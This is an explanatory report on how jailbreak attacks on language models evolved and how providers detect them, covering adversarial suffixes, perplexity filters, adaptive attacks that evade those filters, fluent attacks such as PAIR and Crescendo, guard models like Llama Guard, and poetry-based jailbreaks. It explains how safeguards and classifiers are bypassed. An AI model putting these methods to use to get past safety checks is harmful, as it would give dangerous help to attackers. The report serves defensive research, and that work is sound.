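# How jailbreak attacks on language models changed, and what the change means for detecting them

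## What a jailbreak is and how a detector judges one

A jailbreak is an input to a language model, or a change to the model itself, that makes it give help its developer trained it to refuse. This report covers the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers worry most about help with weapons and cyberattacks. In 2023, the best-known automated jailbreaks added strings of gibberish to a forbidden question, and a simple statistical filter could catch them. By 2025, attackers could also jailbreak a model through its provider, the company that runs it for customers. If the provider let them have the model retrained on their own data, they could submit a training set in which every example looked harmless. Providers use detectors, which are programs that look for signs of misuse, against both kinds of attack. How well a detector works depends on what reaches it,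 what it measures, and how rare misuse is.

### How developers train a model to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result can continue almost any document, including a dangerous one. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts together with good answers and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that those answers become more probable. Written out, the training minimises

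−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th word of the target answer, and π is the probability that the model gives to that word after the prompt and the words before it. Refusals enter as data. The developer mixes in harmful requests whose target answer is a polite no, and nothing in the formula marks that answer as special: it is one more text to imitate. It doesn't take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues, in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

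Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI traditionally used this stage to teach its ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

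A model that learns this way picks up surface cues as well as what makes a request harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which share little besides a verb but which a safety-trained model may treat alike. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to harmless phrases in harmful training requests, which the model also learns to associate with refusing.

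For jailbreaks, wrongly answering a harmful request matters more than wrongly refusing a harmless one. Yuan and colleagues put one technical question to o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, in two wordings. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to h × s, where h scores how helpful the answer is and s how safe it is, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer earns no reward however helpful it is, so the model learns to attend to what its answer contains rather than how the request sounds. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer. But it is still a trained tendency, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails.

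### Why providers add detectors

Attackers have found many such inputs. *Explained*, a November 2026 article by Kumari in Business Standard, lists role-play, disguised wording and conversations that drift by small steps toward a forbidden subject. It traces them to a conflict in training, where developers teach the model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. It is the most valuable kind because the attacker doesn't have to start again with each question.

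Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four leading models, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Other attacks may still work on the last two models, because FAR.AI used a basic set of publicly documented techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

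If a provider relied on refusals alone, one successful jailbreak would leave it with no other defense. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, therefore treats refusal training as one of several layers, along with detecting harmful use and controlling who gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the same reason for the company's own layers, explaining that when one fails, others can prevent the harm or at least raise an alert. Many detectors are classifiers, which are models that label text as allowed or not allowed. A prompt that gets the main model to comply must then also get past a second model with different training, which is harder but still possible. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can jailbreak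 them too.

### What the attacker can reach

Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, uses the usual labels. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the replies. A gray-box attacker also gets limited signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them directly.

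The white-box case is the worst for a provider because there may be no detector at all. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own hardware, where no provider reads the prompts or the answers. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Removing dangerous knowledge before release may not help much either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore capabilities that a developer tried to erase. Providers can therefore detect jailbreaks mostly in models they keep on their own machines.

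Attackers can change a model's weights even when the provider keeps them private, because several providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the normal interface. Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, fine-tuning affects every later conversation with that copy. Hong and colleagues classify malicious fine-tuning as a white-box attack, but attacks through these services don't fit the category neatly, because the customer changes weights he never holds. If the fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, he can ask a forbidden question in plain words, and a filter that looks for strange prompts won't detect it.

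### Four places to look

Everything a customer does with a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, and the provider can look at it in four places.

The earliest thing a detector can judge is the training data that a customer uploads for fine-tuning. A provider can reject the data before training, but must guess from the examples alone what sort of model they will produce. The detector can next check the prompt. Blocking it there wastes little computation because the model hasn't begun to answer, but the attacker controls every word and can disguise the request. The model's answer is closer to the harm because it contains what the attacker is about to receive. A detector can read the answer alone or together with the prompt, and some answers look dangerous only alongside the prompt.

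The last place a detector can look is the account's behaviour over time, which includes what one customer has asked for and uploaded over days or weeks and how often detectors have flagged the account. This history can reveal patterns that no single exchange contains. But this method is slow, and by the time a pattern is clear, the customer may already have most of the answers.

Hong and colleagues also list detection inside the model, where a program reads the model's internal activity as the model processes text. The simplest case is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. A probe is best seen as another way to examine prompts and answers, because the activity it reads comes from them.

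### Unusual, harmful, or part of a harmful whole

Two detectors in the same place can still measure different things. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how a common type of door lock works, then which tools a locksmith carries, and then at what hour a particular street is usually empty. None of these questions is oddly written or harmful by itself, but together, from one person in one evening, they look a lot like preparation for a burglary. A designer has to choose whether a detector will test for unusual text, harmful text, or text that forms part of a harmful whole.

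Anomaly detection, an old idea in computer security, treats whatever departs from normal behaviour as suspect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes it for break-ins to computer networks. The great advantage of anomaly detection is that the defender needn't have seen the attack before. For language models the standard measure is perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a model, and gibberish scores high on it. But plenty of harmless text is unusual too, and this kind of detector misses attacks written in ordinary sentences.

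To build a detector for harm, the defender must decide what counts as harmful. The counterpart in Axelsson's terms is signature detection, in which the defender specifies undesirable behaviour in advance and looks for matches. A modern classifier is much more flexible than a list of signatures, since it learns from labelled examples and can recognise a dangerous request in new words, but drawing the line is still difficult. Anthropic, describing the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, sorts requests into four categories from prohibited to benign, and the middle two contain work that attackers and defenders both do every day. Whether such a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and with whose permission, and the text may not reveal either.

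Hong and colleagues describe attacks in which no single part is harmful. Some split a malicious request into pieces for the model to recombine, and others spread the intent over several benign turns. Pointwise detection, which judges each example or exchange alone, can classify every one correctly and still miss the attack. The defender has to store them, decide which belong together, and compare them, while allowing for the many harmless customers who also ask about locks and tools.

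### Thresholds, false alarms and rare attacks

A detector usually gives each case a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the detector's threshold in a common way. They choose a maximum false positive rate, say 1%, run the detector on harmless prompts, and place the threshold so that only the top 1% of those prompts score above it. This step uses no attacks, so it doesn't fix the detection rate in advance.

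When malicious exchanges are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it has a high detection rate and a low false positive rate. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are malicious, a detector with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

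In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are malicious (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

and it is worth changing the inputs one at a time to see which of them does the work.

| Malicious exchanges per 1,000,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
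|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

Catching every attack barely changes the last column, but cutting false alarms by a factor of ten changes it a lot, as does having a hundred times as many attackers. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for network intrusions. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them involving intrusions, and found that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If a much smaller share of the alarms were real, he expected the people on duty to learn to ignore them.

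Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. If the assistant only declines one question, about one harmless exchange in a thousand annoys a user, and a provider may well accept that. Closing a customer's account over a single flag would be indefensible, since ten times out of eleven the customer did nothing wrong. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 study of the same problem in company networks, proposes waiting-time policies, which set how to respond to a signal when one alarm is such weak evidence about the user. A flag can also just trigger a closer check. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a probe that needs little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system refuses 0.05% of real queries. That 0.05% includes correctly refused attacks as well as mistakes, so it isn't a false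 positive rate, but it does show that a deployed system can operate with few refusals.

When one missed attack could be catastrophic, a provider may deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic set the classifiers for Fable 5 to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, and calls this range of requests a "safety margin". It was stricter about biology, where it blocked almost all queries at launch, expecting many false positives, and sent the affected users to a less capable model.

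This arithmetic assumes that the provider knows its two rates, which is often optimistic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four openly available chat models. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, using tidy instruction-style prompts and a target false positive rate of 5%. It then wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real-user prompts largely fixed this, but MTK then caught fewer attacks, and the drop was uneven. On one model, a small shift in the threshold raised the share of one family of attacks that MTK caught from 11.4% to 100%, while its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a stricter target of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families tested. Those were published attacks by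 people who made no effort to evade the detector, and a 1% false positive rate is still ten times the one in the worked example.

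## 2023: random-looking strings and the perplexity filter

Until the summer of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios that might get a model to misbehave. In July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a search program could find short, meaningless strings that made safety-trained models comply with forbidden requests when added to them. The perplexity filter's early success against these strings, and its limits, shaped much of what came after.

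### How the search works and how far it reaches

To run the search, the attacker needs a model's weights. The search puts a placeholder string after the request and computes the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing to help. It then tries small changes to the string, keeps the one that raises this probability most, and repeats the step hundreds of times. To get a universal jailbreak, a single string that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues ran the search on 25 forbidden requests at once. They tested the results on 100 requests that weren't used in the search. The string found for Vicuna, a small open chat model, worked on 98% of them, and the one found for Meta's Llama 2 worked on 84%.

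Outsiders can't run this search on a model whose weights are private, but some strings found on open models also work on private ones. Zou and colleagues tried strings from small open models on commercial models, using 388 forbidden requests. When a success with any of several strings counted, the attack success rate (the share of forbidden requests that a model answers under attack) was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Single strings had lower success rates. With no string, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 answered 8.0%.

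Researchers can still only partly explain why the strings carry over. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 strings on each of four small models and examined the models' internal activity. A particular direction in that activity is associated with refusing a request, and the strings that worked widely tended to push the activity strongly away from that direction. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether one string would work on both.

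The strings look random because of how the search chooses them. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. The search can put any token in any position, and it keeps whatever makes the model more likely to comply, whether or not the result is readable. Only a tiny fraction of all token sequences make sense to a person, so the search almost always ends on one that doesn't.

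### Measuring how improbable a text is

A language model can also detect this oddness, because it assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it. The log-perplexity of a text with n tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This is almost the formula from supervised fine-tuning, applied to the user's text instead of the desired answer. Perplexity is the exponential of this average.

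The example below compares the phrase "please close the front door" with the same five words in a jumbled order. Its probabilities are made up, and for simplicity each word is one token.

| Fluent phrase | Probability | −log p | Jumbled phrase | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.02 | 3.91 | door | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| close | 0.1 | 2.30 | please | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | the | 0.01 | 4.61 |
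| front | 0.4 | 0.92 | close | 0.0002 | 8.52 |
| door | 0.8 | 0.22 | front | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| **Average** | | **1.61** | | | **6.91** |

The fluent phrase has a perplexity of 5, the exponential of 1.61. This means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. The jumbled phrase has a perplexity of 1,000.

Real attack strings have perplexities in a similar range. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used Zou and colleagues' program to make about 1,400 attack prompts, then measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model that was already old. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. None scored below 200 except some failed attempts that still contained the placeholder.

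### The filter and its first test

The simplest perplexity filter averages over the whole prompt, so fluent text can hide a garbled section. Suppose a prompt has 80 fluent tokens with an average negative log-probability of 1.61 and 20 garbled ones with an average of 6.91. The overall average is 2.67, a perplexity of only about 14, even though a fifth of the prompt is nonsense. The windowed version splits the prompt into stretches of, say, ten tokens, scores each stretch, and flags the prompt if any score exceeds the threshold. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a finer-grained method that looks for individual improbable tokens in their context.

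Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both the whole-prompt filter and the ten-token version in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023), two months after the attack appeared. They used five open chat models, including Vicuna. They set the whole-prompt threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of forbidden requests, measured without an attack string. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. They deliberately chose thresholds at which neither filter flagged a forbidden request in plain words, because the model's refusal training was supposed to handle those and the filter only had to catch the strings.

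The perplexity filter caught nearly all of the attacks. The whole-prompt version let through 0% on four of the five models and 1% on the fifth, and the windowed version let none through. Without a filter, the same attack had succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco, two of the five models.

A threshold chosen this way doesn't fix the false positive rate in advance, so Jain and colleagues measured it afterwards on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions to chat assistants. Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged about 6% of these instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. The rate varied widely between models. The windowed filter wrongly flagged 2.5% when ChatGLM computed the scores and 16% when Guanaco did.

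These false-positive rates are far too high for a filter that blocks prompts on its own. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, as in the earlier example, a whole-prompt filter that caught every attack would also flag about 63,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 630 would be an attack. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" and said that losing one harmless query in ten was untenable. They thought it was more useful as a first check, where a flag sends the prompt to another defence or adds to the evidence against an account.

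### An attacker who knows about the filter

Those results come from an attacker who didn't know about the filter. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind, is a harder test. Earlier research on image recognition gave little reason for optimism, because attackers who knew about a detector had repeatedly found ways around it.

Jain and colleagues changed the search to look for strings that both made the model comply and had low perplexity. The more weight they put on low perplexity, the weaker the attack became. At the largest weight they considered usable, nearly all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the strings worked about as well as adding no string at all.

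A variant with a shorter string did better. It succeeded on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues report the two rates separately, but if they were independent, about one attempt in six would both succeed and pass the filter. That is a low rate for a search that takes so much compute, but an attacker can try again.

Text is harder to attack than images. An attacker can slightly change every one of an image's thousands of pixels, but in text can only swap one whole token for another, and a swap that helps with one goal may ruin the other. Jain and colleagues estimate that the search also takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier.

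They concluded that simple filters might work better for language models than they had for images, and that a defence is useful even if it only makes attacks take much more computation. They also argued against judging every defence by an attacker who can see all of it, since a company can keep its filter private. But their result depended on the weakness of the search programs of 2023, and they left open whether someone would build better ones. They also didn't know whether an adaptive attack prepared on an open model would work on a commercial model behind a private filter.

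In March 2024, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan tested a whole-prompt perplexity filter in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. To avoid arguments about what counts as harmful, they defined any output containing the word "purple" as forbidden and trained three models not to produce it. The filter stopped every ordinary attack string on all three models. Against adaptive attacks, it stopped none on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on the third. A simple change to the prompt was enough to get past the filter, without a better search program.

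This result is conclusive for the whole-prompt filter, which Jain and colleagues had already found easy to pass. It is weaker evidence about the windowed filter, which Kim and colleagues didn't test. Their attacker also knew every detail of the system, and a customer of a commercial provider usually can't find out that much.

### Harmless text that scores like gibberish

The filter also raises false alarms, and a better threshold prevents only some of them. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Ordinary English sentences mostly scored low, but some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. High scores came from prompts with code, mathematical expressions, languages other than English, misspellings or unusual symbols, especially when the prompt was only a word or a short phrase.

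A single typing error can be enough to trigger a perplexity filter. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity to only 237. Typing "goodd" keeps the meaning but raises it to 1,045. The best simple threshold Alon and Kamfonas found, also with GPT-2, was 997, so their filter would have flagged the sentence with the typing error and passed the one with the opposite meaning.

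This is also a question of fairness for speakers of rare languages, whose ordinary questions will repeatedly set off the filter if the scoring model barely knows their language. A provider could score each prompt with a model that knows the language better, but would also need a new threshold. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

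*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers the perplexity filter for a related threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email that Google's Gemini model reads for a user. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms, and that there may be no single threshold and window size that suits every topic.

Alon and Kamfonas partly solved this problem by also considering the length of the prompt. An attack prompt contains a complete request plus a long string, whereas many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, and it caught 355 of the 359 working-style attack strings in their test. It scored 94.2% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and gives more weight to the misses, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold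 of 1,000. Such a classifier no longer flags a short prompt because of a typing error, but it might still flag a long page of unusual code.

### Breaking the string instead of flagging it

Other defences alter every prompt slightly, without trying to decide whether it is an attack. The change is meant to stop an attack string from working while leaving an ordinary request understandable.

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. The paraphrase usually kept the request but dropped the random-looking string, so the model received a forbidden question in plain words, which it could refuse. On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as without an attack. On Alpaca, the rate only fell from 96% to 88%, because paraphrasing relies on the model to refuse, and Alpaca answered 95% of forbidden requests even without an attack.

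Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10 to 15%, so Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. This works rather well with the perplexity filter, because a programmer whose code triggers the filter would get a slightly worse answer instead of none. Paraphrasing also adds delay, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is finished, whereas a classifier can run while the main model is writing.

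Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on how fragile the strings are. They found that randomly changing about 10% of a string's characters could push its success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the answers are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority. If α is the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, and N is the number of copies, the defence succeeds with probability

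Σ (N choose t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With α = 0.8 and five copies, for example, this comes to 94%, compared with 80% for a single altered copy. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed, and always works if fewer have. They present this as a simplification, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic guarantee for the same defence.

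Using five copies also requires running the model five times, and the random typing errors make the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. According to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), changing characters works well against strings produced by search but only moderately against jailbreaks in ordinary wording. In Kim and colleagues' "purple" test, paraphrasing stopped almost every ordinary attack string, but only 10% to 38% of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defense, depending on the model.

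Random-looking strings returned in a 2026 attack, but a much older kind of jailbreak had been passing the perplexity filter all along. Alon and Kamfonas included 79 handwritten jailbreaks for GPT-4, which were in readable English and had about the same perplexity as harmless prompts. The classifier that caught nearly all the machine-made strings missed all 23 of the handwritten jailbreaks in its test.

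## 2023 to 2024: attacks in ordinary language and filters that read for meaning

Handwritten jailbreaks had always passed the perplexity filter because they were fluent, and language models soon learned to write fluent jailbreaks too.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, measured how the shift to ordinary language affected the perplexity filter. They ran 17 attacks on nine language models, using 160 forbidden questions, and repeated the attacks with each of eight defences in place. The filter cut the average success rate of Zou and colleagues' random-looking strings from 57% to 9%. PAIR and TAP, in which one language model writes jailbreak prompts for another, succeeded on 64% and 65% of the questions with or without the filter.

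These rates overstate how vulnerable the models are to attack. With no attack, the models answered 42% of the questions, because the set includes subjects such as political campaigning that they often don't refuse. They answered 8% of the questions on terrorism and 10% of those on physical harm. How much a defence changes the rate is therefore more informative than the rate that remains.

### What fluent attacks leave to detect

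A detector can still test whether a text is unusual in some other way, harmful in itself, or part of something larger that is harmful. Which tests can work depends on the attack.

Role-play prompts give the model a character or story in which its rules seem not to apply, and persuasion prompts argue that it should help. The forbidden request is usually still in the prompt, so a test for harm may detect it. Some of these prompts also circulate online in fixed wording, so they are easier to recognise. In Chu and colleagues' tests, three popular handwritten prompts had success rates of 43% to 62%, which a small classifier called Prompt Guard cut to zero.

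In attacks such as PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that PAIR needs about twenty queries. The request is still harmful, but its wording changes each time, and Prompt Guard lowered PAIR's success rate only from 64% to 56%. A provider might learn more from the account's history than from any single prompt, since one customer has sent many versions of the same refused request.

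Long-context attacks, or many-shot jailbreaking, put a lot of preparatory text before the request. A test for harm can work if the detector checks all of the text. Length alone is poor evidence of an attack, because people also paste whole reports and programs into chat assistants.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft. The attacker begins with a general question and moves toward the forbidden subject in small steps that build on the model's own replies. Each message may be harmless by itself, so a detector is only guaranteed to have evidence of the attack if it reads the whole conversation. The model's last answer may also be plainly harmful, which is one reason developers later built classifiers that read the prompt and answer together.

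### Llama Guard and the written policy

To test for harm, providers needed a program that responds to what a text means. Companies already had tools for moderating social media posts, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools enforced a fixed policy and didn't distinguish between a user's request and an assistant's response. In December 2023, Meta released their alternative, a guard model, which is a language model retrained to label text instead of answering it.

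Llama Guard takes in four things:

- a written policy, with numbered categories and a description of what each allows and forbids;
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's;
- the conversation;
- the format in which to answer.

Llama Guard outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the numbers of the categories violated. A provider can also use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score and choose a threshold. In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

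The policy is part of the input, so a provider can change the rules without retraining the model. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the policy and changed the correct label to "safe", so the model learned to apply the policy it was given rather than a memorised one.

Meta built Llama Guard from the smallest Llama 2 model and had in-house testers label 13,997 prompts and answers, keeping a quarter of them for evaluation. On that quarter, Llama Guard's average precision (precision averaged over all detection rates, where 1 is perfect) was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool 0.588.

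The ToxicChat score is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Meta's own test prompts came from the same source and labellers as the training data, and nearly half were unsafe. Harmful prompts are rarer in ordinary use, so precision would be lower there. The training data was also uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about guns and illegal weapons, a category that includes chemical and biological weapons. Llama Guard scored 0.927 on criminal planning prompts and 0.798 on weapons prompts.

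### Why unfamiliar wording gets through

A guard model learns surface cues from its training examples, just as a chat model does in refusal training. If most of the harmful examples are blunt requests, the guard learns to rely on blunt vocabulary. An attacker can then reword the same request, and a single rewording may get past both the guard and the chat model it protects.

In Chu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard lowered PAIR's success rate from 64% to 46%, and its third version lowered it to 33%. With all eight defences running together, the handwritten texts never succeeded, but PAIR still worked on 16% of questions and TAP on 19%. Some of what got past Llama Guard may have done so because its policy didn't cover the topic, rather than through evasion. None of the six categories in its original policy covers political campaigning, for example.

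More training data helps, and Hong and colleagues have published a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts. But such a collection contains only styles that people have already tried.

### The verse study

Poetry was one style that safety training had apparently not covered. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers, sending each prompt once with no follow-up. They began with 20 handwritten poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. The models complied with 62% of the requests on average, ranging from none for GPT-5 nano to all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

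With only twenty poems, one reply changes a model's rate by five points. Stronger evidence comes from 1,200 harmful prompts in AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark. Bisconti and colleagues had a language model turn these prompts into verse, so each poem had a prose original for comparison.

| Provider | Attack success rate in prose | In verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
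| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| **All 25 models** | **8.1%** | **43.1%** |

The title's description of verse as a universal jailbreak is fair for the five providers at the top of the table, whose models complied with more than half of the requests, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, complied with a smaller share of requests in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%).

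Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people labelled 600 replies as a check. All three were also among the models tested, and one had written the verse. The judges counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so a "success" needn't contain working instructions. Bisconti and colleagues consider their rates a likely lower bound, but they also say that model judges tend to overcount unsafe replies, which would inflate the rates. The gap between prose and verse is harder to dismiss, because the same judges scored both.

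The study used the providers' default settings and didn't test separate guard models, so it offers only indirect evidence about guards. In the GPT-5 family, the smaller models complied with fewer of the handwritten poems, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor. Providers usually want a guard to be small and cheap, so it might miss the harmful request in a poem that the larger model it protects understands and answers.

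Styles other than verse also work. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, reports that rewriting harmful requests in several literary and scholarly styles raised the success rate across 31 models from 3.84% to 55.75%. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that changing the tone of a request raised the rate by more than 50 percentage points in some cases, and attributes this to safety training that concentrates on explicit requests in neutral wording.

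### Separating the goal from the framing

A provider can't block every poem and story, since nearly all of them are harmless. But a model's internal activity may contain better evidence than the text alone. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) found that attention patterns, which record how strongly a model connects each word with the others, clearly distinguish verse from prose, although the model's safety behaviour doesn't make good use of the difference.

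In February 2026, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, proposed a detector that does. They treat a prompt as a goal, which is what the user wants, plus a framing, which is how the user presents it. In their account, a model complies when

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

where r and b list the rewards and penalties of doing the task, ω(F) is the weight that framing F gives to each consideration, and U is a threshold. Suppose a task counts +2 for usefulness and −3 for harm, and U is 0. With both weights at 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a fictional setting halves the weight on harm, the total becomes +0.5 and the model complies, although the goal is the same. Farzam and colleagues assume this rule and don't measure it, but it explains why they look for the framing.

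They assembled 6,269 prompts in which the same goals recur with different framings and the same framings recur with different goals. They trained a small network on these prompts to convert the model's internal activity into two lists of numbers. One list should be similar for prompts with the same goal, and the other for prompts with the same framing.

The FrameShield detector uses only the framing numbers. It records how these numbers vary across about 1,200 harmless prompts, then scores a new prompt by how far it departs from those prompts in the directions where they vary least. Like perplexity filtering, this is anomaly detection, but it looks for unusual framing instead of unusual words.

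On eight open models, the version of FrameShield that reads each model's most informative layer classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads internal activity. Farzam and colleagues also report far higher accuracy than Llama Guard on a smaller set of jailbreaks, for example 96% against 60% with Llama 3, but the two figures don't seem comparable. Llama Guard's reported F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) is 0.75, exactly what 60% accuracy produces on a test that contains only attacks. On such a test, 96% accuracy would produce an F1 of 0.98, but FrameShield's is 0.86, so its test probably included harmless prompts too.

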